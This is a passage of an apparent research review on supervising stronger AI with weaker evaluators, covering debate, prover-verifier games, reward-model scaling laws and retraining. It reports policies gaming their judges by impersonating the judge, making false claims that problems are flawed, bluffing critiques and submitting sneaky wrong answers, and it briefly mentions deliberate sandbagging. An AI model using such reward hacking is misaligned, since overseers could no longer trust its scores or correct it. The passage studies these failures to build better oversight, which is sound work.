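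Complexity theorists have worked out how much a verifier gains by questioning a prover. If the prover can only hand over a written proof, a polynomial-time verifier can check "yes" answers to problems in the class NP. If the verifier can also ask random questions, it can check answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

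Debate reaches PSPACE in a way that is easier to picture. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 training AI systems to argue against each other before a judge. Suppose they debate whether White can force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves, with ten options at each move. There are 10⁴⁰ possible games, far too many to search. The debater who says White can force a win plays White, and the other plays Black. The judge only has to know the rules, follow this one game and check who won. If both debaters play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

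The result depends on perfect play, since a debater who is right but plays badly will lose. Perfect play might require more computation than any real system has. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises later theory that addresses this. One design, doubly-efficient debate, requires only polynomial computation from the honest debater and gives a dishonest opponent no advantage even if it has exponentially more. Another is meant to reduce the risk of persuasive arguments too tangled for the judge to evaluate. These guarantees still require a judge that can reliably settle the final, simplest claim, and an essay or a research plan may not reduce to claims of that kind.

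### Is evaluation generally easier than generation?

Among alignment researchers, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano have argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, while John Wentworth has argued that this is not true in general. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that many proposals for supervising highly capable AI rely on the hypothesis that evaluation is easier.

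Many everyday examples suggest that checking work is easier than doing it. A mathematician may need only an afternoon to follow a proof that took years to find, and people who couldn't design a phone can tell whether it makes calls. But the same people can't tell whether the phone leaks their messages, so a manufacturer that wanted only to please buyers would have little reason to prevent leaks.

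Computer science also provides a counterexample, in which evaluation is harder than generation. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

However, an evaluator can avoid having to judge every possible program by accepting only those that obviously stop, such as programs whose loops all run a fixed number of times, and rejecting the rest. A policy can then earn a high score only by writing programs that the evaluator can check, but the evaluator also rejects some good programs. This approach works when developers know which features make an output safe to accept. They often don't know this when the concern is something like a subtle security flaw.

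So both sides are right about some tasks. Even where evaluation is easier for ordinary outputs, optimisation can steer the policy towards outputs the evaluator misjudges.

### Training a policy to give checkable answers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether neural networks could learn a sound check for themselves. The evaluator tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the policy sends it a message arguing for "yes" even when the correct answer is "no".

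In one task, the evaluator has to report the colour of a small plus sign in an image of 10 by 10 red and blue squares. It can process only part of the image, so the policy suggests where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the evaluator and gave the policy more resources. They first continued training the policy, then replaced its messages with ones that a numerical optimiser had tuned directly to persuade the evaluator. The evaluator rejected all the false claims from the policy and 99% of those from the optimiser. An evaluator trained with a policy that always tried to help rejected none. (The paper calls this measure both precision and specificity, but only specificity fits the figures, because both evaluators also accepted every true claim.)

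The evaluator withstood these attacks because it could check the message against the image. The policy can direct the evaluator to the most misleading patch, but it can't put a plus sign there. These are toy tasks for which a sound check exists, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their searches may have missed some false proofs.

They also prove that the order of play matters. If the policy commits to a strategy first and the evaluator adapts, the policy does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the evaluator commits first and anticipates the policy's best response, the game settles on a complete and sound check, provided the evaluator can represent one. In ordinary co-adaptation, the frozen evaluator also commits first, but without anticipating the policy's response. Being predictable is dangerous for an evaluator with only partial checks, but not for one with a sound check.

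Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models and grade-school maths problems. They used models from the GPT-4 family, and in their main example the evaluator had a thousandth of the policy's pretraining computation. Each round had two phases:

1. They trained the evaluator from its original state to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the starting policy and the policies of all earlier rounds.
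2. They trained the policy in two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convincing.

In its sneaky role, the policy is trained to find exploits so the next evaluator can learn from them. Over the rounds, the policy needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that the evaluator scored as highly as correct ones. The mistakes also became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious errors, while later ones might mistranslate a single phrase into an equation.

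Kirchner and colleagues then attacked the evaluators with separately trained policies, using three reward schemes. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against an evaluator a hundredth of the policy's size, measured by computation. Against an evaluator a thousandth of the policy's size, two of the three attacks still succeeded until the last of the five rounds. Larger evaluators were therefore harder to exploit, but one far smaller than the policy could withstand these attacks.

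Larger evaluators helped only up to a point. Training became unstable when the evaluator was a ten-thousandth of the policy's size, but an evaluator as large as the policy did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a policy very similar to its evaluator can more easily simulate the evaluator's mistakes, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, an evaluator that matches the policy could be easier to exploit in this kind of training.

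They also ran a version closer to ordinary co-adaptation, in which the policy had no assigned role and was rewarded only for high scores. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the policy's solutions were correct, and the evaluator then learned from solutions from throughout the round. Overoptimisation generally took longer to appear in later rounds. Evaluators between about 0.3% and 1% of the policy's size benefited most from retraining.

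The label source for these small evaluators had the correct answer to every training problem, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would resist a larger policy on tasks without known answers.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that the helpful policy, which was trained to write checkable solutions, solved fewer problems than a policy trained only to get correct answers, a loss they call a legibility tax. The helpful policy still solved many more problems than the starting model, and its solutions stayed as easy to judge as that model's. The solutions of the policy trained only for correctness became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds per solution judged them much less accurately. A separate model that rewrites finished solutions for the evaluator might reduce the legibility tax.

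### A critic that trains alongside the policy

Debate training is meant for tasks where developers don't have the correct answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported, as its title indicates, that such training made judges more accurate. The Google DeepMind researchers Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether it also stops a policy from exploiting its judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.)

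In one experiment, researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the basic version, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which saw the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. For example, if six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the policy earned a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

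Without a critic, the score kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. It also used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a post about the experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that a policy trained directly against the judge learned to hack it in every set-up they tried.

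With the critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of collapsing. The best accuracy on problems held out from training was:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers, but that is only about 2 percentage points. The stability is more important, because developers without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

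Slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking. For the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the policy to write solutions. The judge was also not very weak, since it could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at the start.

The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on its visible output, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but did not limit the critic's hidden reasoning. Even then, the critic quibbled about the wording of problems, and with the longest limit it used bold text and emphatic language. The limit may also have prevented it from explaining subtle errors.

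A further experiment made the judge much weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the policy answer the critic slowed it further, bringing accuracy almost to the level achieved with the normal judge and critic. But the arguments got worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the policy replied with capital letters and accusations.

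Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty is not the main concern, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the policy that writes solutions. A critic that attacks every solution can still be useful if its attacks succeed more often against wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues cite another experiment in which the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections, yet the policy's accuracy rose.

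### What the judge still has to do

A critic can improve the evaluation without any change to the judge. Suppose it finds a share f of the errors in wrong solutions, and that it bluffs whenever it has found none. Let v be the share of valid critiques that the judge accepts, and b the share of bluffs. The judge then rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones by

f × (v − b)

If f is 0.9, v is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the difference is 54 percentage points. If the critic becomes so persuasive that b rises to 0.7, the difference falls to 9 points, although the critic still finds just as many errors. If v and b are equal, the difference is zero however many errors the critic finds. This simple model ignores what the judge notices by itself, but it separates the two abilities the system needs, which are the critic's skill at finding errors and the judge's skill at telling valid critiques from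 bluffs. The critic's skill can grow with the policy, particularly if they are the same model.

The experiments suggest that the judge is often the limiting factor. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or may have changed its verdicts too rarely. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, so it might still have to solve the problem itself after the critic had exposed a flaw. This removes much of the advantage of checking.

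Elasky and colleagues found a similar pattern without any training. They tested five pairs of a weaker judge and a stronger debater on programming and logic problems, and compared having the policy debate a critic with having it defend its answer unopposed. Debate made the judges clearly more accurate in three pairs and had no measurable effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, adding a critic made the judge much less likely to check anything.

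The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problems itself. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from the critic even though it solved only 12.5% of the logic problems on its own, compared with 62.5% for the debater. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), concludes that debate helps once the judge is above a threshold of capability. The original experiment had only five pairs, so it is uncertain where that threshold lies and whether it rises as debaters become more capable.

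It is also unclear how much the critic has to adapt. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't train with the policy gave no benefit. The results differed in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), where the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many solutions to each problem and selected those the judge scored highest. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting more strongly for high scores reduced accuracy when there was only a judge, and adding a critic countered this. Optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference.

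The type of optimisation may explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment selected among at most 20 solutions at a time, without changing the model, so the policy couldn't learn a trick that worked across problems. Training can teach such tricks, as happened with the impersonated judges, and the policy can learn to exploit a fixed critic along with the rest of a fixed evaluator. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will eventually find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

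Developers can also make bluffing harder without improving the judge. For example, when the weakened judge's critic invented quotations, a program could have rejected any that didn't appear in the solution. Like Freivalds' test, that check takes very little computation and works however capable the critic is. The judge would then have to decide only the disputes that such checks can't settle.

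## How do evaluator size and policy size affect exploitation when the evaluator is fixed?

When a task has neither an easy check nor a useful critic, developers can still try to strengthen the evaluator by making it larger. Several experiments measure how much this helps, and some also vary the size of the policy. All of them freeze the evaluator while the policy trains, so they show how exploitation develops when the evaluator doesn't adapt to the policy, and they serve as the baseline for experiments that retrain the evaluator.

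### Scaling laws for reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked with language models from the GPT-3 series. A gold evaluator with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy against each reward model using reinforcement learning and, separately, *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

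With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how strongly exploitation reduces it later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

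Larger reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. A small reduction in β can make a large difference because quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1. For example, if α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106, and the gain in quality at the peak rises from 1.8 to 3.1.

The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of 12 million, so the policies were 100 and 500 times larger than the reward model. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same. The larger policy should have overoptimised sooner if exploitation depended on how much larger the policy was than the reward model. It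 started with better answers and gained less from training. The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters, which is larger than one policy and half the size of the other.

The 6-billion-parameter policy moved less per training step than the smaller one, so comparing policies at equal KL divergence did not hide faster movement by the larger policy. One explanation that Gao and colleagues consider is that reinforcement learning mostly reweights what the starting policy already produces, so a larger policy is just a better imitator of the human demonstrations it learned from. They tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that the laws may break down for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

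The amount of training data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same data four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially. Larger reward models gave better results overall but didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to get past this threshold. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues say that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up. (The footnote concerns the data threshold, not the comparison of policy sizes.)

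### Five small reward models instead of a large one

A larger reward model usually requires a larger pretrained language model, which is expensive. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, instead trained five reward models of the same size on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. This increases the computation per judgement without making any single network larger. They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

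- taking the average
- taking the lowest score
- taking the average and subtracting a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement lowers the score

Suppose four of the reward models give an exploit 3 points and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give an honest answer 1.5. The exploit scores higher on the average, by 2.2 to 1.5, but the honest answer scores higher on the minimum, by 1.5 to −1, and on the average minus half the variance, by 1.5 to about 0.9.

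The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold evaluator had 7 billion, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In most of the experiments, Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. There was no overoptimisation with the two cautious rules, but the policy could still exploit the average when the labels were noisy.

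Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited the improvement in quality.

Using an ensemble added to the benefit of larger reward models. It still helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so that size alone had not removed the errors that the ensemble corrected. But the five reward models had the same architecture, pretrained network and labels, so they probably shared any blind spots too.

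### When a more capable agent finds a worse solution

Policy size made a large difference in earlier experiments. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed scoring rules by hand and varied the number of parameters in the agents by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. For five of the nine rules, larger agents achieved lower true quality. For four of those five, the drop was sudden, which they call a *phase transition*.

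In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes, but the scoring rule measured the average speed of the cars. The agent controlled a few of the cars, including some waiting to merge onto a highway. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp instead of merging. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the highway, but the people in the stopped cars could not finish their commutes.

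Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, its score stayed about the same but true quality fell. In the pandemic simulation, more accurate information about infections slightly lowered true quality.

Greater capability wasn't always harmful. In Riverraid, one scoring rule rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although true quality was measured by the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points, so they did better on both measures.

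The kind of flaw seems to matter. Only one of the four rules that measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights led to lower true quality in larger agents, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or only part of the right one. Nine rules are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about scores that omit something the designers value.

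These results conflict less with those of Gao and colleagues than they may appear to. Gao and colleagues compared two policies that differed in size by a factor of five, so they could easily have missed a threshold outside that range. The scoring rules used by Pan and colleagues also contained a few very high-scoring exploits that took some skill to carry out, such as coordinating stopped cars, while a reward model may have many small errors that even the smaller policy can exploit. The experiments by Pan and colleagues show that a more capable policy can find worse exploits. They don't show how large an evaluator would have to be to prevent them, because hand-written rules have no size or skill to vary.

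### Judges and policies for creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of both sides. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, and theirs judged short stories. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They trained a gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It was right 79% of the time on pairs held out from training.
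2. The gold evaluator labelled about 22,000 pairs of stories, and they trained judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on these labels.
3. Policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt. A judge chose the better one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner and less likely to write ones like the loser. The judge stayed fixed throughout.
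4. The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and they turned the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

They trained two kinds of judge at each size. *Answer-only* judges gave a verdict immediately and were trained on the correct verdicts. *Reasoning* judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct verdicts.

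Increasing the judge's size continued to help even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 with a judge of the same size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The largest judge's 163-point lead over the same-size judge corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. Reasoning judges also benefited from size, but less consistently. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,488 and 1,437).

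This does not mean that the judge has to be the larger of the two. Raychev and colleagues also gave the larger model to the policy instead, which allows a comparison at the same total size:

| | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion policy, 4-billion judge | 1,645 | 1,402 |
| 4-billion policy, 8-billion judge | 1,513 | 1,488 |

With answer-only judges, the higher-rated combination paired a policy with a judge half its size. But the ratings were of the finished stories, not of how much exploitation occurred, and a larger policy writes better stories to begin with.

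The effect of policy size also depended on the kind of judge. Larger policies achieved higher ratings under a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, but peaked earlier under the reasoning judge of the same size. With the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the recorded training, at around step 460, whereas the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. The largest policy still had the highest peak, so it would have been the best choice if training were stopped at the right time.

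The reasoning judge's ratings didn't reflect the decline. When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. (These gold ratings come from a separate set of comparisons and can't be compared with the ones above.) The judge and gold ratings are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give an exploitation gap, but their movement in opposite directions is enough to identify overoptimisation.

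Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they do not claim to have identified the cause. Each curve comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the difference in timing.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of the eight combinations of judge size and policy size, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average advantage was 126 points.

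With 4-billion-parameter judges, this advantage grew with the size of the policy:

| Policy size | Advantage of the answer-only judge at peak |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | 113 |
| 4 billion | 135 |
| 8 billion | 302 |

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the advantage was 41 points for the smallest judges and 269 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. If the difference arose because the reasoning judges were too small for the larger policies, making the judges larger should have reduced it. The uncertainty is considerable, since the interval for the 41-point advantage includes zero.

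Within a single training run, a judge's accuracy was also an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy it trained. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge was right 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version produced the better policy.

This can happen because a test on human-written stories measures the judge's error rate on those stories, whereas the policy learns from the judge's verdicts on its own stories, which change as it trains. Two judges with the same error rate can also push the policy in different directions, depending on which pairs they get wrong. Scattered mistakes may do little harm, but if a judge always prefers the same trick, the policy can learn to use it.

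The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The gold evaluator may also favour one side. It is an answer-only model from the Qwen3 family, like the judges, and it was trained on votes on human stories, so it may be unreliable on stories from a heavily optimised policy. In one answer-only run, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line, and most readers would probably not see that repetition as good writing. Raychev and colleagues also had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of them, which is too close to an even split to settle the question.

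The benefit of larger judges was measured with the same gold evaluator. A larger model of the same family might match its scores more closely without being any better at recognising good writing. No people rated the policies' stories.

### Is it the judge's skill or its lead?

If a larger judge works better, the reason could be its own skill or its lead over the policy. To separate these, an experiment needs to compare different judges that have similar leads over their policies. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems against judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer.

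He measured how far the judge's acceptance of wrong answers had moved from its starting level towards 100%. For example, if a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% later, it had moved halfway. These are the averages over steps 101 to 150 for three judges from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Judge size | 0.5-billion policy | 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 97.5% | 96.5% |
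| 3 billion | 81.6% | 65.4% |
| 7 billion | 37.4% | 41.4% |

The size of the judge affected exploitation much more than the size of the policy did. The larger policy exploited the 3-billion-parameter judge less than the smaller one did.

Two of these runs tested whether a judge's lead over the policy determines how long it resists exploitation. The 3-billion-parameter judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, while the 7-billion-parameter judge was 4.9 times the size of the larger one. Despite its greater relative size, the 3-billion-parameter judge got halfway to accepting every wrong answer about 3.5 times sooner. It also had the larger lead when measured by skill, so neither measure of the lead predicted which judge would last longer.

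Size wasn't a reliable measure of the judge's skill either. Against the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended up at 37%, 67% and 85%. Across all 12 pairs of judge and policy, exploitation correlated more strongly with how well the judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones before training (−0.69) than with the judge's lead in skill (−0.30). Wang says that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

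Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It had 0.6 billion parameters against the policy's 1.5 billion, and it ended up at 98%. This is no worse than the 96.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, but there was hardly any room for it to be worse. The small judge could also solve nearly as many of the problems as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges much less skilled than the policies they score.

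Training against these judges hardly improved true quality. Under the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to almost 100%. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed at 33%. Training on the correct answers didn't detectably help the smaller policy, although it raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The exploits were mostly ordinary-looking mistakes. In one accepted solution, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

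The larger policies in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) give a similar result. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, and a panel of three more capable models served as the reference. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the criteria the evaluator had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel models.

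With a 7-billion-parameter policy and medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak evaluator and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share under the weak evaluator again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. By this measure, a policy more than four times as large did not exploit the evaluator noticeably more.

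*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that training with supervision from weaker models can also recover the full performance of a model that deliberately underperforms, provided that model can't tell training from deployment.

### What retraining could change

Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to estimate the effect of retraining. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same throughout and the distances add up, the total gain in true quality under reinforcement learning is

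d × (α − β log d + β log k)

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It increases with β, so under these assumptions a weaker reward model gains more from retraining than a stronger one.

In the earlier illustration, α was 1 and β was 0.4 for the small reward model and 0.3 for the large one. With both models fixed, the gain at a distance of 10 (a KL divergence of 100) is 0.8 for the small model and 3.1 for the large one. Retraining the small model once, halfway through, raises its gain to 3.6, so retraining could more than make up for the difference in size.

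This calculation assumes that the retrained reward model scores the new policy as accurately as the first one scored the original. That assumption fails if the policy exploits a blind spot, as the larger traffic agents did when the rule measured only speed. The formula must also fail for very large k, since it implies that retraining more often can raise quality without limit.

The fixed-evaluator results also suggest how often developers might have to retrain. If they retrained the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 200 steps, the first correction would come well before the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 320, but 70 steps after the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked. A larger policy could therefore require more frequent retraining, even if the judge could learn every correction it needed. In Wang's experiments, a larger judge took longer to exploit, which gave developers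 more time. Both policies took about 20 steps to move the 3-billion-parameter judge 30% of the way towards accepting every wrong answer, and between 45 and 50 steps to move the 7-billion-parameter judge as far.

More frequent rounds leave fewer new labels for each. If the threshold of 2,000 comparisons holds elsewhere, a reward model trained from scratch on only the labels from a small round would learn almost nothing, so developers would need to keep the labels from earlier rounds.

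The effect of retraining on an ensemble is harder to predict. New labels might correct errors that all members share, which a fixed ensemble can't do. But they might also make the members more alike, and the cautious scoring rules work only when members disagree about an exploit. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would bring similar gains when developers retrain the reward models on fresh data.

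## What happened when evaluators were retrained during training?

Gao and colleagues only estimated the effect of retraining, but Wolf and colleagues tested it. Their reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, their policy had 410 million, and a gold evaluator with 7 billion supplied the labels.

### Four rounds with a small reward model

In the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the policy's gold score, which measures true quality, below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from their original state kept a positive gold score at the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score had narrowed.

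The evaluator might have improved because it saw newer outputs or because it saw more of them. In one version, Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model only on the latest 1,000 labelled prompts, so the amount of data stayed constant. That version also avoided the collapse, which suggests that fresh labels help even without extra data. The version that kept all the old labels did even better, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

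Improvement flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every version. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts roughly this kind of slowdown, since its retraining term grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The second round adds 0.69 units, while the fourth adds only 0.29. The formula doesn't strictly apply here, because it describes a policy that continues from where it stopped. Four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining overoptimisation would shrink towards zero or settle at a fixed level, in which case the total damage would keep growing.

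Average scores also did not show the full disagreement. In every round, the distributions of the two scores diverged again once the policy had moved far from the outputs the reward model was trained on. They diverged fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore reduced the disagreement at high KL divergence but did not remove it.

Correcting the evaluator did not always restore the policy's performance. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting it, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long optimisation had made its outputs less varied, so later training had little variety to learn from. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy gave steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimised runs still did not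 recover. These failures resemble the point of no return in the oversight-league proposal, except that developers could avoid them by going back to the original policy.

The 160-million-parameter reward models consistently outperformed the smaller ones. Size helped most when the developers combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging the smaller models' scores gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone. With the larger models, taking either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the labels.

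A reward model one-sixth the size of the policy could do this well because it learned from the gold evaluator's labels. The gold evaluator had 100 times as many parameters as the smallest reward model, and each round of retraining passed on some of its judgement about the outputs the policy was then producing. The gold evaluator also served as the measure of true quality, so the experiment could not reveal any blind spots that the reward model learned from it.

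### Retraining at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the evaluator at every training step instead of once per round. The policies, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, learned to solve maths problems. The evaluator, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, was at least as large as either policy and received the correct answer to each problem, which the policies did not.

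The labels came from a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the correct one. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions, because it often failed to recognise an answer in an unusual format. About 28% of the solutions it rejected were correct, so using its rejections as labels would have taught the reward model many mistakes. Hong and colleagues used it mainly to find correct solutions. They had a copy of the policy's starting model rewrite each one to end in a wrong answer, then trained the reward model to score the original above the rewrite.

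These are the Llama policy's average scores on five maths benchmarks:

| Source of reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.50 |
| Fixed reward model | 24.80 |
| Answer-checking program alone | 42.19 |
| Retrained reward model | 42.69 |

The Qwen policy showed the same pattern. On grade-school problems, its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 30.8% with the fixed reward model and rose to 77.0% with the retrained one. Around step 120, the fixed model's scores jumped to nearly the maximum as accuracy collapsed. The retrained model's scores stayed near 0.5.

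Retraining the reward model therefore improved the Llama policy's result by almost 18 points. But the developers could have got a result only half a point lower by using the label source as the evaluator. The experiment shows that retraining can stop a policy from exploiting a learned evaluator, though in a setting where a reliable check that took few resources was already available.

The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of solutions hardly changed, staying near 89.7% throughout training, compared with 89.4% before any updates. Two evaluators with almost the same general skill thus had opposite effects on the policy, depending on whether the developers kept updating them.

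One explanation is that the updates corrected the reward model mainly on the kind of solution the policy was writing at the time, which would barely show on a fixed test. Any such correction was partly indirect, because the wrong solutions in the training pairs were rewrites rather than exploits the policy had found. Another explanation is that each update moved the reward model's errors around, so none lasted long enough for the policy to learn it. Developers could distinguish the two by freezing the final reward model and training a fresh policy against it. The fresh policy would do well if the updates had removed the exploits, but would collapse as the original did if they had only moved the errors.

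### Errors that the policy can learn

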